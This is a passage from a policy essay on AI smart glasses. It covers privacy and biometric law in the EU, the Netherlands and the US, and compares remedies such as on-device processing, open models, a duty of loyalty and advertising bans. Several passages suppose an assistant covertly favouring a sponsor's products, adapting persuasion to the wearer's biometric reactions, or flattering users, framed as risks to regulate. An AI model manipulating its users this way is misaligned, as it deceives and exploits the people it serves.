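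The EU's AI Act restricts several uses of biometric data, including emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with limited exceptions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, warned on 1 December that some biometric features in AI glasses could be illegal. The Act also bans AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover a scheme that cheated people out of their savings, but probably not an assistant that persuades a technician to buy an unnecessary strainer. However, EU consumer law already forbids hidden advertising.

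A Dutch court may soon decide how much responsibility a maker of smart glasses bears. Consumentenbond and two digital rights groups want Meta to prevent covert recording, stop training AI on the recordings, and halt Dutch sales until it complies. CNA's *Dutch groups ask court to halt Meta smart glasses sales* reports that they asked for penalties of €100,000 a day for each defendant, up to €100 million. Meta's lawyer replied that a company can't be held responsible for every deliberate misuse, and denied that Meta trains AI on the images in violation of European law. Biometric Update expects a ruling by 24 December. Germany's consumer federation has announced its own legal action, and Norway is considering a ban on face recognition in smart glasses, according to Biometric Update's *Norway targets facial recognition in smart glasses as privacy concerns grow*.

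Android Authority's *Lawmakers push for mandatory smart glasses recording lights* reports that the United States has no national rule requiring wearable cameras to show when they are recording. A Pennsylvania bill would require a recording light and, with few exceptions, forbid wearers from recording people without permission. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to SlashGear's *New Proposed Law Aims To Put A Recording Light* (2026). In October, California's governor vetoed a bill against secretly recording people with wearables in private areas of businesses.

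State laws on biometric data have had more effect. Facebook was sued under Illinois's law over face recognition in photos, and in 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion to settle similar allegations. Meta also faces proposed class actions over images from its glasses. Senators Ron Wyden and Ed Markey have asked the company about accidental recording, human review and AI training, according to Engadget's *Senators are looking into 'serious privacy risks' with Meta's AI glasses* (2026). Fox Rothschild's *Do We Have An Expectation Of Privacy In Public?* (2026) notes that owners may be able to opt out of AI training, but the people they record may not.

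Most of these rules and cases concern what the camera collects, and few deal with what a company may show or say to the wearer. In the US, the general federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices could cover a sponsor's secret influence, but a regulator would first have to find out about it.

### Comparing the remedies

Processing pictures on the glasses or phone would keep many of them away from company servers and human reviewers. This is the best of the commonly suggested ways to protect bystanders, although small batteries limit what it can do. But it doesn't prevent manipulation, because a model on the technician's phone can favour a sponsor's strainer as easily as one in a data centre. It doesn't rule out face recognition either, since NameTag was designed to match faces on the phone.

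Open models, which anyone can download and run, would give the wearer more control. A plant could choose its own model, test it on known faults and refuse updates until it had checked them, so the assistant wouldn't change overnight. But downloading a model doesn't reveal why it prefers one strainer to another, and the camera software might still belong to the glasses' maker. An open model can also help a wearer who wants to harm others. The 2025 study of exploitative AR conversations used one, and a maker's ban on face recognition is hard to enforce once people can install whatever they like.

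A duty of loyalty would require the company to act in the wearer's interests, much as a lawyer must act in a client's. The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have argued for such a duty in privacy law. It could cover sponsored recommendations, omissions that benefit the company and tactics not yet invented, so a regulator wouldn't need to list them all. Its breadth also makes it hard to enforce. If the assistant recommends a new strainer, the company can say the reason was the technician's safety, and a court would need internal records to show otherwise. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to a similar proposal in 2019, partly because companies that make their money from advertising would owe loyalty to users while also having to serve their shareholders. A duty to the wearer also does little for the people the wearer films.

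A ban on certain advertising is narrower but easier to enforce. A law could forbid sponsors from paying for influence that adapts to a wearer's reactions, and inspectors could check whether data from the wearer's eyes, face or heart reaches the system that chooses what to promote. Such a ban would have prevented the coffeehouse scene. It would not stop a company from steering people towards its own products, or from making an assistant that flatters them to keep them paying.

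Rules on advertising and local processing would probably do the most good soonest, because outsiders can check whether companies follow them. A duty of loyalty would help with the cases those rules miss, if regulators could see the instructions a company gives its assistant.

### Many assistants and one company

Zuckerberg prefers personal assistants to "one big AI", and they would avoid part of the danger of relying on a single system that decides what everyone should want. A technician could ask their assistant to save money while a colleague asked theirs for the safest repair, and nobody would have to choose one goal for both.

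But assistants that all run on one company's models also share its source of income. Lake quotes Zuckerberg saying Meta's formula is to build for billions of people and "focus on monetizing [the products] once you get to scale". Meta and EssilorLuxottica had about 80 per cent of the world smart glasses market in 2025, according to CNA.

Suppose 10 million wearers each ask their assistant to help choose a product once a month, and an update changes one choice in a hundred in favour of a sponsor. The sponsor gains 100,000 sales a month. The update changes each wearer's choice only about once in eight years, so no one is likely to notice.

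Having more suppliers would help if they favoured different things. If ten equally popular assistants each leaned in a random direction, independently of the others, their average lean would typically be about a third of a single assistant's (1/√10 ≈ 0.32). If all ten sold influence to the same sponsor, their leans would add up instead of partly cancelling out.

Personalisation can also make central control harder to detect. If a single AI gave everybody the same answer, people could compare it with other evidence and complain together. When two personal assistants give different answers, their owners may assume the assistants are responding to their different needs. Outside auditors could run many test accounts to look for a pattern, but the company would have to let them.

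The assistants would be more independent if wearers could choose the model, decide when to update it and take their stored memories to a competitor. The GDPR gives people a right to move data they have provided, but generally not what a company has inferred about them. A technician who changed suppliers might therefore be able to transfer years of questions about pumps, but not the old supplier's estimate of which answers the technician would believe.
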